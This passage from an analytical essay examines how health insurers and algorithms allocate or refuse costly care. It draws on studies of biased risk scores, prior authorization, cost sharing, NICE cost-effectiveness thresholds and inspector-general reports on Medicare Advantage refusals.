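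There is little later evidence on such programs. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review commissioned by AHRQ, found 17 studies that measured how algorithms affect gaps between groups. Only one, the Obermeyer study, concerned programs of this kind. The actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare data and reported no indication of racial bias. Such a result is reassuring only if the test compares scores with illness, because Optum's algorithm would have passed a test that compared scores with cost.

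The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), written by some of the original researchers, reports that they have replicated the result with other organizations and describes similar errors in other tools. One is the Emergency Severity Index, which most American emergency departments use to decide which patients to see first. It combines a nurse's judgment of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. At one medical center, the researchers found that it caught critical conditions more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. Tipton and colleagues describe two other studies in which the index rated non-White patients as less urgent, though those studies allowed that the patients might have arrived with milder complaints.

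Another possible repair is to keep future cost as the target and remove some of the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all the available inputs, and the other left out past spending and demographic details. At every program size, the model with fewer inputs selected more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

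Past spending helps predict future spending partly because people who can easily see a doctor this year can usually do so next year. Among patients with the same illnesses, a model that uses past spending will therefore favor those with good access to care.

### The tail of cost and the tail of need

The Obermeyer study is difficult to use as evidence of harm to expensive cases, because a high predicted cost was an advantage in this program. The hospital offered extra help to the patients it expected to be expensive, partly in the hope of preventing costly emergencies. Because the program selected patients by expected cost rather than need, it missed sick people on whom doctors and insurers had spent comparatively little.

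The hospital missed people because the algorithm predicted the wrong thing. The hospital was not trying to avoid them, so this was not pressure. It was not quite neglect either, since Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample, enough to affect an average, and the algorithm predicted their spending accurately.

If an insurer used the same scores to decide whose claims to examine, it would burden the patients whom the program had helped and mostly leave alone the sick people whom the program had missed. So the study is strong evidence that a bad proxy can send help to the wrong people, but it does not explain why an insurer would refuse an expensive claim, because the insurer wants to know what the claim would cost and has measured that correctly.

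### Who pays when an insurer refuses rehabilitation

Externalized costs explain refusals better. The following figures, all invented, are the expected costs over the next few years for the stroke patient who needs a stay in a rehabilitation hospital.

| Cost | Who pays | If the insurer approves | If the insurer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospital | Insurer | $30,000 | $0 |
| Nurses and therapists at home | Insurer | $2,000 | $8,000 |
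| Return visits to hospital | Insurer | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Extra days in the first hospital while everyone argues | Hospital, which receives a fixed price | $0 | $5,000 |
| Earnings her daughter gives up to care for her | Family | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Nursing home | Medicaid | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$51,000** | **$68,000** |

The nursing home figures are based on an assumed cost of $100,000 per stay and an assumed 10 percent chance that she will need one after rehabilitation, or 25 percent without it.

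The insurer pays $35,000 if it approves and $14,000 if it refuses, so refusing saves it $21,000. But refusing adds $38,000 to the combined bill for the hospital, the family and Medicaid, raising it from $16,000 to $54,000. Counting everyone's costs reverses the decision, because approval is $17,000 cheaper overall. The table also leaves out the patient's own loss if she never walks again, which would strengthen the case for approval.

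The insurer would approve the stay if it had to pay more than about 55 percent of the extra $38,000 in shifted costs. But if the patient were likely to change insurers soon, the next insurer would pay some of the $6,000 for return visits, and the first would have even more reason to refuse.

Now suppose another patient would recover just as well at home. Her return visits, her family's lost earnings and her risk of needing a nursing home would be the same either way. Approval would still cost $51,000 in total, but refusal would cost only $32,000, even with the wasted days in the hospital, so refusal would save $19,000 overall. The insurer itself would save $24,000, close to the $21,000 it saved by refusing the first patient. There is therefore little difference in its accounts between this refusal and the first, which raised the total cost.

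### Who can measure the harm

A full count requires somebody to find the missing numbers. The insurer can calculate its savings from its own payment records, but the daughter's lost earnings may not be recorded anywhere. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes dividing the work for algorithms like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Before using one, a health system would check its own claims data to see whether enrollment would match clinical need. The developer and the health system, with an independent auditor, would also examine what the target measured and for whom. After launch, the health system would keep reporting who had enrolled, since patients who distrust the program or cannot navigate it may never join.

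Medical records still omit people who never reached a doctor. The *Playbook* acknowledges that Obermeyer and colleagues' count of chronic conditions has this weakness, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients with poor access to care also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured one.

Diabetes is a useful example because a blood test can reveal cases that doctors have missed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted doctors' diagnoses from age, weight and race. Compared with data that included blood tests, the model underestimated the risk for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

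Without blood tests for everyone, researchers can try to correct for the missing diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) did this using prior knowledge of how poor access to care reduces diagnosis. The corrected model predicted actual diabetes better than ordinary regressions on diagnoses did. Adding insurance status to an ordinary regression made its predictions worse, presumably because the regression fitted the lower rate of diagnosis among uninsured people. The correction depends on the prior knowledge being accurate. One organization in the *Playbook* planned instead to collect the missing data, by sending home-testing kits to patients who had never had the blood test but whom a model rated as high-risk.

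Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose that refusing rehabilitation raises a patient's risk of dying within a year from 1 to 1.5 percent, and that the sum counts a death as a loss of $10 million. Each refusal then adds an expected loss of $50,000, more than twice what the insurer saves. But researchers would need about 7,700 refused patients and as many approved ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. An insurer that refused 500 such requests a year would take about 15 years to reach that number. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because the refused patients were probably healthier to begin with.

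An operator that waits for statistically significant evidence before counting a harm in effect counts it as zero for years. Several insurers could pool their data, or researchers could study a more common outcome, such as return visits to hospital. But return visits are also a proxy for what matters to patients, and people who have trouble reaching a hospital would again look healthier than they are.

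### Whether a correct sum is enough

Measuring every loss correctly would not prevent neglect, as the example of the device with a single setting showed. It also would not rule out a grave loss to one person for the sake of small gains to many.

For example, an insurance plan might have a million members, one of whom will die without a $3 million drug. Paying for it would add $3 to everybody's premium. If the plan values the rest of his life at $2 million, letting him die minimizes the total cost. The plan has used no proxy and shifted no cost to outsiders. Many people would still object that he loses his life to save the other members $3 each, an amount they wouldn't notice.

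In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue that people should judge an algorithm by its consequences and design it to maximize total benefit, including years of life, quality of life and money. They warn that rules meant to protect particular groups can hurt those groups.

Coots and colleagues' main example is lung cancer screening, which they assume does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 2 percent. In data from a large screening trial, 62 percent of White participants were above that level, compared with 74 percent of Black, 36 percent of Hispanic and 35 percent of Asian participants. A rule that screened 62 percent of every group would include many Hispanic and Asian people at low risk, who could expect more harm than good. It would also exclude Black people with risks between 2 and about 2.6 percent, who could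 expect to benefit. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may sometimes prefer a more equal distribution to a larger total benefit, but they want them to make that trade-off openly.

A defender of the sum could first reply that the money for the $3 million drug may be worth far more than $3 to some of the other members. If the plan has a fixed budget for care, paying for the drug might mean refusing 60 other people operations that cost $50,000 each. This is a good answer when the savings pay for other patients' care, but not when they go to shareholders or slightly lower premiums.

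The other answer is that the members might have agreed to the trade in advance. Before anyone knew who would fall ill, each member faced a one-in-a-million chance of needing the drug. A member who would rather keep $3 than insure against that chance has chosen the same outcome that minimizing the sum produces, and people accept comparable risks whenever they drive somewhere to save time. But this defense works only if the members faced similar risks. A man born with the disease never faced those odds, so he would have had no reason to agree.

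## The view that the most expensive cases are where savings do least damage

On a third view, savings fall mainly on the most expensive cases but do comparatively little damage there. By the time a patient's bill reaches $150,000, it probably already includes the treatment that mattered most, such as emergency surgery. A manager would then be cutting a fourth scan, an extra week of monitoring or a brand-name drug with a cheap equivalent. Someone whose bill for the year is $300 may have had one appointment and one course of antibiotics, and cutting either would lose most of the benefit.

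People who hold this view expect low-value care to be concentrated where costs are high, because insured patients pay only a small part of the price and fee-for-service payment gives doctors little reason to stop treating. Economists call the resulting extra use moral hazard. The money spent on a week in hospital that does one patient no good could also buy years of insulin for another. On this view, an operator that targets its largest bills is doing roughly what a conscientious planner would do.

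The argument concerns the last dollars spent on a costly patient. An operator that refuses a whole treatment also cuts the first dollars, which may save the patient's life. Evidence of waste in the most expensive cases is therefore not enough to show that cuts there do little damage, because the cuts must also remove that waste rather than useful care.

### Long-term care hospitals

Long-term care hospitals treat very ill people who have just left an ordinary hospital, many of them after intensive care. In *Long-Term Care Hospitals*, Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2023) argue that these hospitals exist because of a payment rule, not a medical need. When Medicare introduced fixed hospital prices in the early 1980s, regulators exempted about 40 former tuberculosis and chronic-disease hospitals because the new prices might not have covered their long stays. To qualify, a hospital needed an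 average patient stay of at least 25 days. By 2014 more than 400 hospitals qualified, most of them for-profit, and Medicare was paying them $5.4 billion a year.

Their patients are among the most expensive, and more than a quarter die within 90 days of leaving the first hospital. In 2014 the average stay lasted 26 days and cost Medicare $36,000, compared with 25 days and $12,000 in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also provides medical care and therapy.

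Long-term hospitals take sicker patients, so comparing death rates at the two kinds of institution would be unfair. Einav and colleagues instead used an event study, comparing outcomes before and after the first long-term care hospital opened in each of 186 local areas between 1998 and 2014. They adjusted for lasting differences between areas, national changes and trends already under way, so a sudden change at the opening probably came from the new hospital. To find the effect on each patient sent there, they essentially divided the change in an outcome by the change in the share of patients going. For example, if an opening led to another 2 percent of patients going to long-term hospitals and raised Medicare's spending by an average of $600 across all patients, each additional referral would have cost $30,000.

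About four fifths of the patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, and most of the rest would have gone home. Sending a patient to a long-term hospital raised Medicare's spending by $29,583 and left the patient, or the patient's supplementary insurer, owing another $2,420. Patients did not measurably benefit. They were no more likely to get home within 90 days, and deaths in that period rose by an estimated 10.1 percentage points, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect or a fall of up to 2.6 points. The sickest patients did not seem to benefit either, since the estimate for those who had been on a ventilator was also an increase in deaths.

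Medicare pays these hospitals $5.4 billion a year, but only about 85 percent of that, or $4.6 billion, is extra spending, because most of the patients would otherwise have needed some other care. Einav and colleagues conclude that Medicare could save the $4.6 billion every year without harming patients if it paid the hospitals what it pays skilled nursing facilities.

The researchers could not measure pain, mobility or comfort. Improvements in these would have to be worth about $1,100 per day of the stay to justify the extra spending. The estimates also leave out the fifth of patients who would have gone to a long-term hospital even without one nearby, and who may have had more to gain.

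Part of Medicare's saving would also be a cost to somebody else. A referral to a long-term hospital shortened the patient's stay in the first hospital by 8.6 days, and the first hospital mostly receives a fixed price. If each day costs that hospital $1,500, ending the referrals would cost it almost $13,000 more per patient, and the combined saving for Medicare and the hospital would be about $16,700. That is still a lot of money, and most of the patients would have somewhere cheaper to go. Medicare Advantage plans already send far fewer hospital patients to institutions for follow-up care, and some of their refusals may do less harm than one would expect from the price of the care refused.

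### Prior authorization for expensive drugs

A patient who cannot have an expensive drug may end up with no drug at all. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured how often this happens in Medicare Part D, in which private insurers provide drug coverage. They studied low-income people, who pay almost nothing for any drug their plan covers. If their plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, and they do not choose another, Medicare randomly assigns them a qualifying plan. About 91 percent of those studied stayed in the assigned plan.

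The plans' rules vary widely. In New York in 2009, six of the nine plans open to these people covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those required prior authorization. Because people were subject to the requirement at random, the researchers could measure its effect by comparing people in plans with and without it.

Insurers require authorization mainly for expensive drugs that few people take. By 2015, the drugs that needed it made up 3.6 percent of prescriptions and 20 percent of spending. The most expensive 5 percent of brand-name drugs needed authorization 59 percent of the time.

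Prior authorization reduced the number of people taking a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of those who went without it took a related drug, and the other half took none. Brot and colleagues estimate that the restrictions saved $96 per person per year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending. They estimate that the paperwork cost doctors and insurers a combined $10 or so, based on earlier studies of the cost per request. The savings depend on which drugs insurers choose. If insurers had extended the requirement to every drug they covered, the additional paperwork would have cost more than the extension saved.

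Most people who went without the drug probably never received a refusal. Brot and colleagues assume that insurers refuse about 4 percent of requests, a middling figure from earlier research, which is far too few to explain a 27 percent fall in use. More often, it seems, the doctor prescribes something else, or the patient learns about the requirement at the pharmacy and never goes back to the doctor. An insurer can therefore approve nearly every request and still prevent much treatment.

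After subtracting paperwork costs, prior authorization saved about $86 per person per year. Whether the lost drugs were worth more than that depends on who stopped taking them. The researchers estimated the drugs' value to patients from how other people's use changed when a subsidy lowered what they paid. The loss was about $56 per person per year if prior authorization deterred the people who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if it deterred people at random. Both figures may be too low, since people often underestimate what a drug does for them.

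Some evidence suggests that the restrictions affected the right people. Use dropped less for types of drug with large expected benefits. Among people with five or more chronic conditions, a related drug replaced 79 percent of the lost use, compared with 38 percent among people with none. But the estimates of health effects were too imprecise to show whether the restrictions did affect the right people. Restricting all of a person's existing drugs might have cut deaths by 20 percent or raised them by 14 percent.

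Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, had better information about who should have received the drugs. They studied treatment for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid program, where some plans require prior authorization only below or above a certain age. A patient might fill a prescription without approval just before turning 21 and need the insurer's approval for the same drug a month later. Little else changes in that month, so a sudden drop in use is probably due to the requirement. Plans without the age limit had no such drop.

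Prior authorization reduced the use of ADHD drugs by 14.7 percent on average. The researchers obtained the plans' approval criteria through public records requests. They counted patients as meeting the main criterion if they had an ADHD diagnosis, either in their records or predicted by software from their other diagnoses. Use fell by 17.6 percent among these patients and by 24.2 percent among everyone else, so the requirement deterred unsuitable patients somewhat more. But most people taking the drugs were suitable. For every 10,000 members, about 56 suitable patients and 13 others stopped or never started. Suitable patients accounted for 81 percent of the fall, although insurers would presumably have approved most of their requests.

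Diagnosis is a lenient test of suitability, because one plan also required evidence that the patient had tried other drugs. Most people who take ADHD drugs are also far from being the most expensive patients. The study is more useful as evidence of how restrictions affect drug use. One plan restricted only some ADHD drugs for children under 6, and other ADHD drugs replaced almost all of the lost use. Another plan restricted nearly all ADHD drugs starting at age 21, and total use fell by 29.4 percent at that age.

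### What else the money could buy

The efficiency case also depends on what happens to the savings. The opportunity cost of a treatment is the good that the same money would have done elsewhere. That good is hard to trace in American insurance but clearer in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) has a fixed annual budget and must pay for a new drug by doing less of something else.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which drugs to buy. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at half that quality. NICE divides a drug's extra cost by the number of QALYs it adds and compares the result with a threshold. The standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until April 2026 and is now £25,000 to £35,000, following a government decision. According to DIA Global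 Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees using the old range looked for a cost per QALY below the lower figure, weighed other factors such as uncertainty if it fell between the two, and did not consider a drug cost-effective above the higher one.

Unlike a cost-minimizing objective, a cost-effectiveness threshold does not count a high price by itself against a treatment. A £200,000 operation that adds ten QALYs costs £20,000 per QALY and passes, while a £500 cream that adds 0.005 QALYs, or about two days of full health, costs £100,000 per QALY and fails. An operator that looked only at its own costs would much rather drop the operation than the cream.

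If the aim is to get the most health from the budget, the threshold should match the health the NHS gives up when it pays for a new drug. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated this by comparing death rates in areas that had more or less to spend on particular diseases. They found that the NHS gained a QALY for about every £13,000 of additional spending in 2008, which is roughly £20,000 in today's money. If that is right, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY takes 1.75 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had to infer much of the effect on quality of life from data on deaths.

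Governments may have other aims in setting the threshold. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* sets out a new power for ministers to set the core threshold. NICE has said that the higher threshold is meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, and expects it to add three to five new medicines or uses a year. Unless the NHS receives more money to pay for them, the money will come from other patients' care.

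### Extra weight for severe illness

The calculation so far gives a QALY the same value whoever receives it. Under rules that NICE introduced in 2022, its committees can multiply the QALYs gained by severely ill patients by 1.2 or 1.7. The higher weight applies if, with existing treatment, the patient would lose at least 18 QALYs to the illness, or at least 95 percent of the QALYs that someone of the same age and sex without the illness could expect.

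Suppose a new cancer drug costs £60,000 more than existing treatment and adds 1.5 QALYs. The patient could have expected another 20 QALYs without the cancer, but can expect only 0.8 with existing treatment. Her expected loss is 19.2 QALYs, or 96 percent, so she qualifies for the higher weight by both absolute and proportional loss.

| | Without the weight | With the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | £60,000 | £60,000 |
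| QALYs counted | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1.7 = 2.55 |
| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | about £23,500 |
| Compared with £25,000 to £35,000 | Too expensive | Acceptable |

The weight reverses the decision, but other patients still give up just as much health. At £20,000 per QALY, the £60,000 would have bought them three QALYs, so paying for the drug reduces the population's total health by 1.5 QALYs. Even the weighted benefit of 2.55 QALYs is smaller than the three that other patients lose. If some of those patients are also severely ill, their QALYs should receive extra weight too, which would further weaken the case for the drug.

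The best-known argument for accepting less health in total is the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* On this view, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express that is to score each life by the square root of its QALYs and add up the scores. Raising one person's lifetime total from 9 to 16 QALYs increases the sum by one, since the square root goes from 3 to 4, and so does raising another person's from 64 to 81. Seven QALYs for somebody who would have died in childhood then count as much as 17 for somebody who would have reached old age anyway.

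The priority view, unlike the view that equality is valuable for its own sake, does not imply that there is something good about making healthy people ill, even when this helps nobody, because it narrows the gap between them and the sick. The priority view is also less extreme than a minimax objective, which counts only the worst-off person, because a large enough benefit to healthier people can still outweigh a smaller benefit to sicker people.

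NICE's weights fit the priority view only loosely. They depend on how much health a patient is about to lose, not on how much the patient has already had. An 85-year-old who will lose nearly all of her remaining four QALYs can get the same weight as a 30-year-old who will lose 20. Someone who applied the priority view to whole lives would favor the younger patient.

The priority view cannot justify paying extra for long-term care hospitals if they do patients no good, because a benefit of zero multiplied by 1.7 is still zero. The priority view matters when a costly treatment works but the same money would do somewhat more for healthier people. In that case, a defender of the efficiency view and a prioritarian can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to pay.

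Rarity, like severity, can be a reason to pay more for the most expensive cases. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for very small groups of patients are hard to develop and test. On the same £20,000 estimate, other patients lose 15 QALYs for each one gained from a drug at the top of that range.

### When patients decide what to give up

Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, found that charging patients more for prescription drugs caused deaths. If much of the spending on heavy users were wasteful, charging them more should do little harm.

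*The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, a working paper (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2021), uses an oddity in Medicare Part D. Under the standard plan in 2008, patients paid about a quarter of the price of their drugs until total spending for the calendar year reached $2,510. They then paid the full price until spending reached $5,726, and very little after that. People could join in the month they turned 65, and the $2,510 limit was the same whenever they joined. Someone who joined in February could therefore use $228 worth of drugs a month through December before having to pay full price, while someone who joined in September could use $628 worth. Since people don't choose their birth month, the two groups should otherwise have been similar, and their early drug use and death rates were indeed similar.

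Each $100 reduction in this monthly budget raised the monthly death rate by 0.0164 percentage points, a 13.9 percent increase. That is about 16 more deaths a month per 100,000 people, on top of about 118. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers repeated the analysis on 544 similar groups whose birth months did not affect their budgets, such as people aged 66. The real estimate was at the 97.8th percentile, so about 2 percent of these comparisons produced a larger effect.

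The timing makes coincidence less likely. Death rates differed significantly only in December, when many people who had joined early in the year had used up their budgets and were waiting for prices to reset in January. The difference had disappeared by February. Early joiners were also a few months older, but their age would explain only about a tenth of the difference in deaths.

An earlier version of the analysis by Chandra and colleagues reported that monthly deaths rose 32.7 percent when the price patients paid rose 33.6 percent. The 32.7 percent figure is not directly comparable with the published estimate, which replaces it.

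Patients with a greater need for their drugs cut back on them more. For each $100 reduction in the monthly budget, people at high risk of a heart attack or stroke cut their heart and blood pressure drugs by 2.46 days' supply in December, compared with 0.60 days among people at lower risk. Stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be more dangerous than never having taken them. Most patients seem unaware of this. In a survey of 65-year-olds, only a third thought that going without their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

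Chandra and colleagues estimate that preventing these interruptions would extend life at a cost of $11,321 per year of life, well below the $100,000 to $200,000 that American analysts commonly accept. The charges therefore fail the efficiency view's own test, because the drugs that patients stopped taking would have done more good than almost any other use of the money.

### Why the results differ

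The studies concern different cost-control tools, which leave patients with different alternatives. Most patients who do not go to a long-term care hospital still receive weeks of care in a cheaper institution. About half of patients whose drug needs prior authorization end up on a related one. Patients who have used up their drug budget must pay the full price of every drug, so they have fewer ways to avoid the cost, and many wait until January, when the budget resets.

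The people making the decisions also differ in what they know. Doctors choose where to send a patient after a hospital stay and can judge whether a cheaper drug will do. The patients in the birth-month study had to decide for themselves what to stop taking, and those in most danger cut back most. But a doctor's involvement does not guarantee a good choice. In Pennsylvania, doctors handled the authorization requests, yet most of the patients who went without ADHD drugs had the right diagnosis.

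None of the four studies covers the full range of expensive cases. Einav and colleagues studied some of the most expensive patients in Medicare, but only one service, which happened to have a good substitute. Brot and colleagues studied expensive drugs, and the people who take them are not always expensive patients overall. Chandra and colleagues' main estimate comes from 65-year-olds between the 71st and 97th percentiles of early drug spending, who are fairly heavy users but not extreme ones.

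The top 3 percent, by contrast, spent enough to get past the full-price stage, so those who joined early in the year were paying less by December than those who joined late. The early joiners filled more prescriptions, and fewer of them died. Chandra and colleagues are cautious about this result because the group is small and mixed. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the heaviest users can most safely do without their drugs.

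The harm from a cut therefore depends largely on what the patient gets instead, and a cost-minimizing objective pushes an operator toward leaving the patient with nothing. Suppose an insurer restricts a $5,000 drug. If the patient switches to a $700 alternative, the insurer saves $4,300, but if the patient takes nothing, it saves $5,000. The insurers that Brot and colleagues studied covered only drugs for these patients, so if an untreated patient later needed hospital care, Medicare paid the bill.

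## Whether insurers refuse costly care more often than medical need explains

Medicare Advantage insurers refuse requests for expensive care after a hospital stay much more often than requests for cheaper care. They may be refusing it because of the price, or doctors may be requesting it for many patients who would do just as well somewhere cheaper.

### Refusals after a hospital stay

The best recent figures come from the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services. In June 2026 it published two reports on requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* is about long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which give intensive therapy to people recovering from strokes, brain injuries and similar conditions. *Medicare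 Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) is about skilled nursing facilities. According to Dehoff (2026), the 19 insurers covered 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members. In June 2024 they received about 3,200 requests for long-term care hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares these results with traditional Medicare's average payments for 2023. The last column of the table is derived from the other columns.

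| Setting | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | Average payment per stay | Insurer's saving per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 | about $24,300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 | about $11,200 |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 | about $1,600 |

For comparison, insurers refuse less than 8 percent of requests across all services.

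If patients request 100 stays in a long-term care hospital, the insurer refuses 65. Patients appeal 36 percent of those refusals and win 36 percent of the appeals, so 13 percent of the refusals are overturned and about 57 of the 100 patients never get the stay. At $43,000 per stay, those refusals save the insurer about $2.43 million, or $24,300 per request.

This calculation assumes that private plans pay what traditional Medicare pays, that the refused stays would have had average costs, and that nobody submits a second request or appeals further. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing requests and, more importantly, of the care patients receive instead. If every patient refused a long-term care hospital or rehabilitation went to a skilled nursing facility, the savings per request would fall to about $15,300 and $3,700, respectively. Patients refused skilled nursing might go home with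 visits from nurses and therapists. Thirty days of such visits cost Medicare about $1,900 in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That would leave a saving of about $1,400 per request. Refusing long-term care hospitals would still save the most and refusing skilled nursing the least, but the saving for rehabilitation would be much closer to that for skilled nursing.

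Insurers therefore refuse most often where refusing saves them the most, as one would expect if they were refusing care because of its cost. But a conscientious reviewer might produce the same pattern. Long-term care hospitals seem to do little for most of their patients that a skilled nursing facility would not, so refusing 65 percent of requests for them might be reasonable. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, made a similar point when it replied that the reports ignored "wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care".

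### Who appeals and who wins

Insurers overturned nearly every appealed refusal in the cheapest setting but only about a third in the most expensive one. This seems at first to be evidence against the idea that insurers treat the most expensive patients worst.

However, insurers refused few skilled nursing requests. About eight of every 100 requests for long-term care hospitals led to a refusal that the insurer later reversed, compared with seven for rehabilitation and two for skilled nursing. If unappealed refusals were as likely to be wrong as appealed ones, insurers would have wrongly refused about 23, 23 and 11 of every 100 requests, respectively. A patient who requests an expensive setting is therefore more likely to get a refusal that would not hold up on appeal, even though refusals of skilled nursing are more likely to be overturned than refusals of the other two.

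These estimates depend on who appeals. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so many of the 82 percent of skilled nursing refusals that went unchallenged may have been justified. But some people with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal and have nobody to do it for them. The appeals show only that 17 percent of the skilled nursing refusals ended in approval, and the share that should have been approved could be much larger.

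Insurers also reverse refusals for reasons other than error. The hospital may have sent in a missing record. KFF suggests that insurers may also want to protect their plans' star ratings, Medicare's public measure of quality. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to grant the ones it receives.

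Similarly, an insurer that upholds its own refusal may still be wrong. Medicare publishes detailed admission criteria for rehabilitation and skilled nursing, but its manuals contain none for long-term care hospitals. According to the Senate report, insurers typically use criteria from outside companies instead. A refusal is easier to defend when Medicare has no detailed rule it could violate, which may be partly why so few of these appeals succeed.

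Patients who win an appeal still get their care late. An initial refusal delayed the requested care by five to six days on average, and patients usually spend that time in a hospital bed. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry quotes the inspector general, who notes that people with brain injuries who wait longer for rehabilitation tend to recover less function and need more care later.

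Insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40 percent of the nursing home residents whose doctors requested it, compared with 11 percent of other members. A nursing home resident already has a bed, often paid for by Medicaid or the family, so the insurer can refuse and the patient still has somewhere to stay. Reviewers may also have judged that residents with long-standing disabilities had less to gain from therapy. The inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, find out which explanation is right.

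### Differences between insurers

Comparing insurers within one setting avoids some of these problems, because the patients all request similar care at similar prices. Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* gives refusal rates for the three largest insurers and the average for the other 16.

| Insurer | Long-term care hospital | Inpatient rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Health (Aetna) | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
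| UnitedHealthcare | 71% | 66% |
| Average of the other 16 | 42% | 41% |

At the other extreme, UPMC, a nonprofit Pennsylvania insurer that also runs hospitals, refused 8 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, according to Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026).

At least some of the insurers must be applying different standards, because it is hard to believe that 92 percent of one insurer's requests deserved approval and only 20 percent of another's did. Part of the gap may have other causes, since patients differ between insurers, and doctors who work for the same organization as the insurer may learn not to send it weak requests.

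The spread does not show which standard is right. UPMC may have been paying for stays that did no good. It also does not prove that cost explains the difference, because all of these insurers keep what they save by refusing. For-profit plans refused more often than nonprofit ones, and according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care*, the investigators thought this might reflect financial incentives but said they could not determine from the data how many refusals were improper.

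Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that CVS refused half of its rehabilitation requests and then reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed skilled nursing refusals. These rates suggest that weak requests were not the only reason for refusals, because insurers should win most appeals if they were. AHIP says that many refusals are due to missing documents and other administrative problems. That could explain the reversals, though it would also mean that patients were waiting in hospital because of paperwork.

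Some insurers hand these decisions to a contractor. The largest is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for UnitedHealth's competitors. It refused 73 percent of the requests it handled for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent of those for rehabilitation, more than insurers' own staff or other contractors did. For skilled nursing it refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers' own staff and 9 percent for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. If naviHealth refused more because it received more doubtful requests, more of its refusals should have been upheld.

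The industry also objects that the figures are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for the plans, told Fierce Healthcare that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets. That number does not show whether refusals have fallen in the most expensive settings.

### How far reviewers disagree about need

Judging whether insurers refuse more care than medical need explains requires deciding how much care patients need, and experts disagree widely about this. In *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026), the inspector general examined 200 rehabilitation stays from the year ending September 2022 that traditional Medicare had already paid for. An outside contractor had a rehabilitation physician check each stay against Medicare's rules, and only 42 met them.

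Groups representing rehabilitation facilities and physicians then reviewed the 158 failures and reported an error rate in "the high teens to low twenties". For 19 of these stays, they explained in detail why they thought the reviewer was wrong. CMS, which writes the rules, agreed with them on 14 and with the reviewer on five.

The insurers' refusal rate of 54 percent would look lenient by the outside reviewer's standard, under which 79 percent of the stays broke the rules, but it looks far too high by the industry's standard. The comparison is loose because the audit covered completed stays in traditional Medicare, and many of the faults were missing or late paperwork, which can occur even when the patient badly needed the stay. Still, a 54 percent refusal rate cannot by itself show that insurers are refusing necessary care.

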